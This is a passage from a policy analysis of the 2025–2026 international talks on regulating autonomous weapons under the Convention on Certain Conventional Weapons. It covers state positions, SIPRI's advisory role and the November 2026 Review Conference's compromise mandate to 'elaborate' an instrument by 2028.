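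Türkiye's statement on the last day shows how little some governments thought they were accepting. Its delegate said that references to "control and human judgment", a phrase in which "human" applies only to judgment, created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. The delegate listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those worded as "must", where the December draft had "should", but insisted that it only reflected a state's existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the explicit duty to review weapons. The delegate also rejected any reading that would require states to share source code or training data.

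### Two objections to more study

SIPRI kept advising states while the GGE worked. The two governments that helped SIPRI launch Blanchard and Goussac's 2025 paper on multilateral policy also supplied the GGE's chair and the president of the 2026 Review Conference. SIPRI evidently had access to people who could shape the process, but the joint launch is not evidence that either government changed its position because of the paper.

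Supporters of a treaty and governments that consider existing law sufficient both raise objections that apply to SIPRI's approach, although neither group was addressing SIPRI. Before the Review Conference, three campaigning organisations argued that more than a decade of expert discussion had clarified the main issues. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out their call for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria had told a preparatory meeting in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining issues. If they are right, further case studies could give opponents of a treaty a reason to wait.

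They seem right about the political disputes, since another scenario would probably not have persuaded Russia to accept a treaty. But research could still help with the drafting, because somebody has to decide what counts as a significant modification, or how much error is acceptable near civilians. States could do that work during negotiations instead of treating it as a condition for starting them.

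Russia said at the same meeting that international law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Under this position, SIPRI's control measures would be optional.

Existing law is hard to rely on because governments disagree about what it requires. If the United States and Austria can't agree on whether the law demands human control, two armies could use the same weapon in the same way and reach opposite conclusions about whether the attack was lawful. Russia could point out that states also disagree about "feasible" precautions and manage without a treaty on each weapon. But courts and armies have had decades to apply that term to weapons that people aim, and have much less experience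 with weapons that choose their own targets.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. When the CCW's parties met in Geneva the next month, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and the dispute prevented the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention.

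The parties agreed only after 4 a.m. on 21 November, the day after the conference was due to end. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the GGE will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The group can recommend a binding protocol, but the parties would have to agree to it.

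The choice of verb may matter less than the fight over it suggests, because the GGE's new mandate leaves the legal form open and requires consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore still block a binding text in 2028. In 2019, on a proposal Russia sponsored, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. That committee's mandate specified a convention and did not give every state a veto.

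UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments used such processes to write treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the consent of the main military powers. They could do the same for autonomous weapons, using the elements the GGE has agreed and restoring some of what Russia and the United States had removed. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out.
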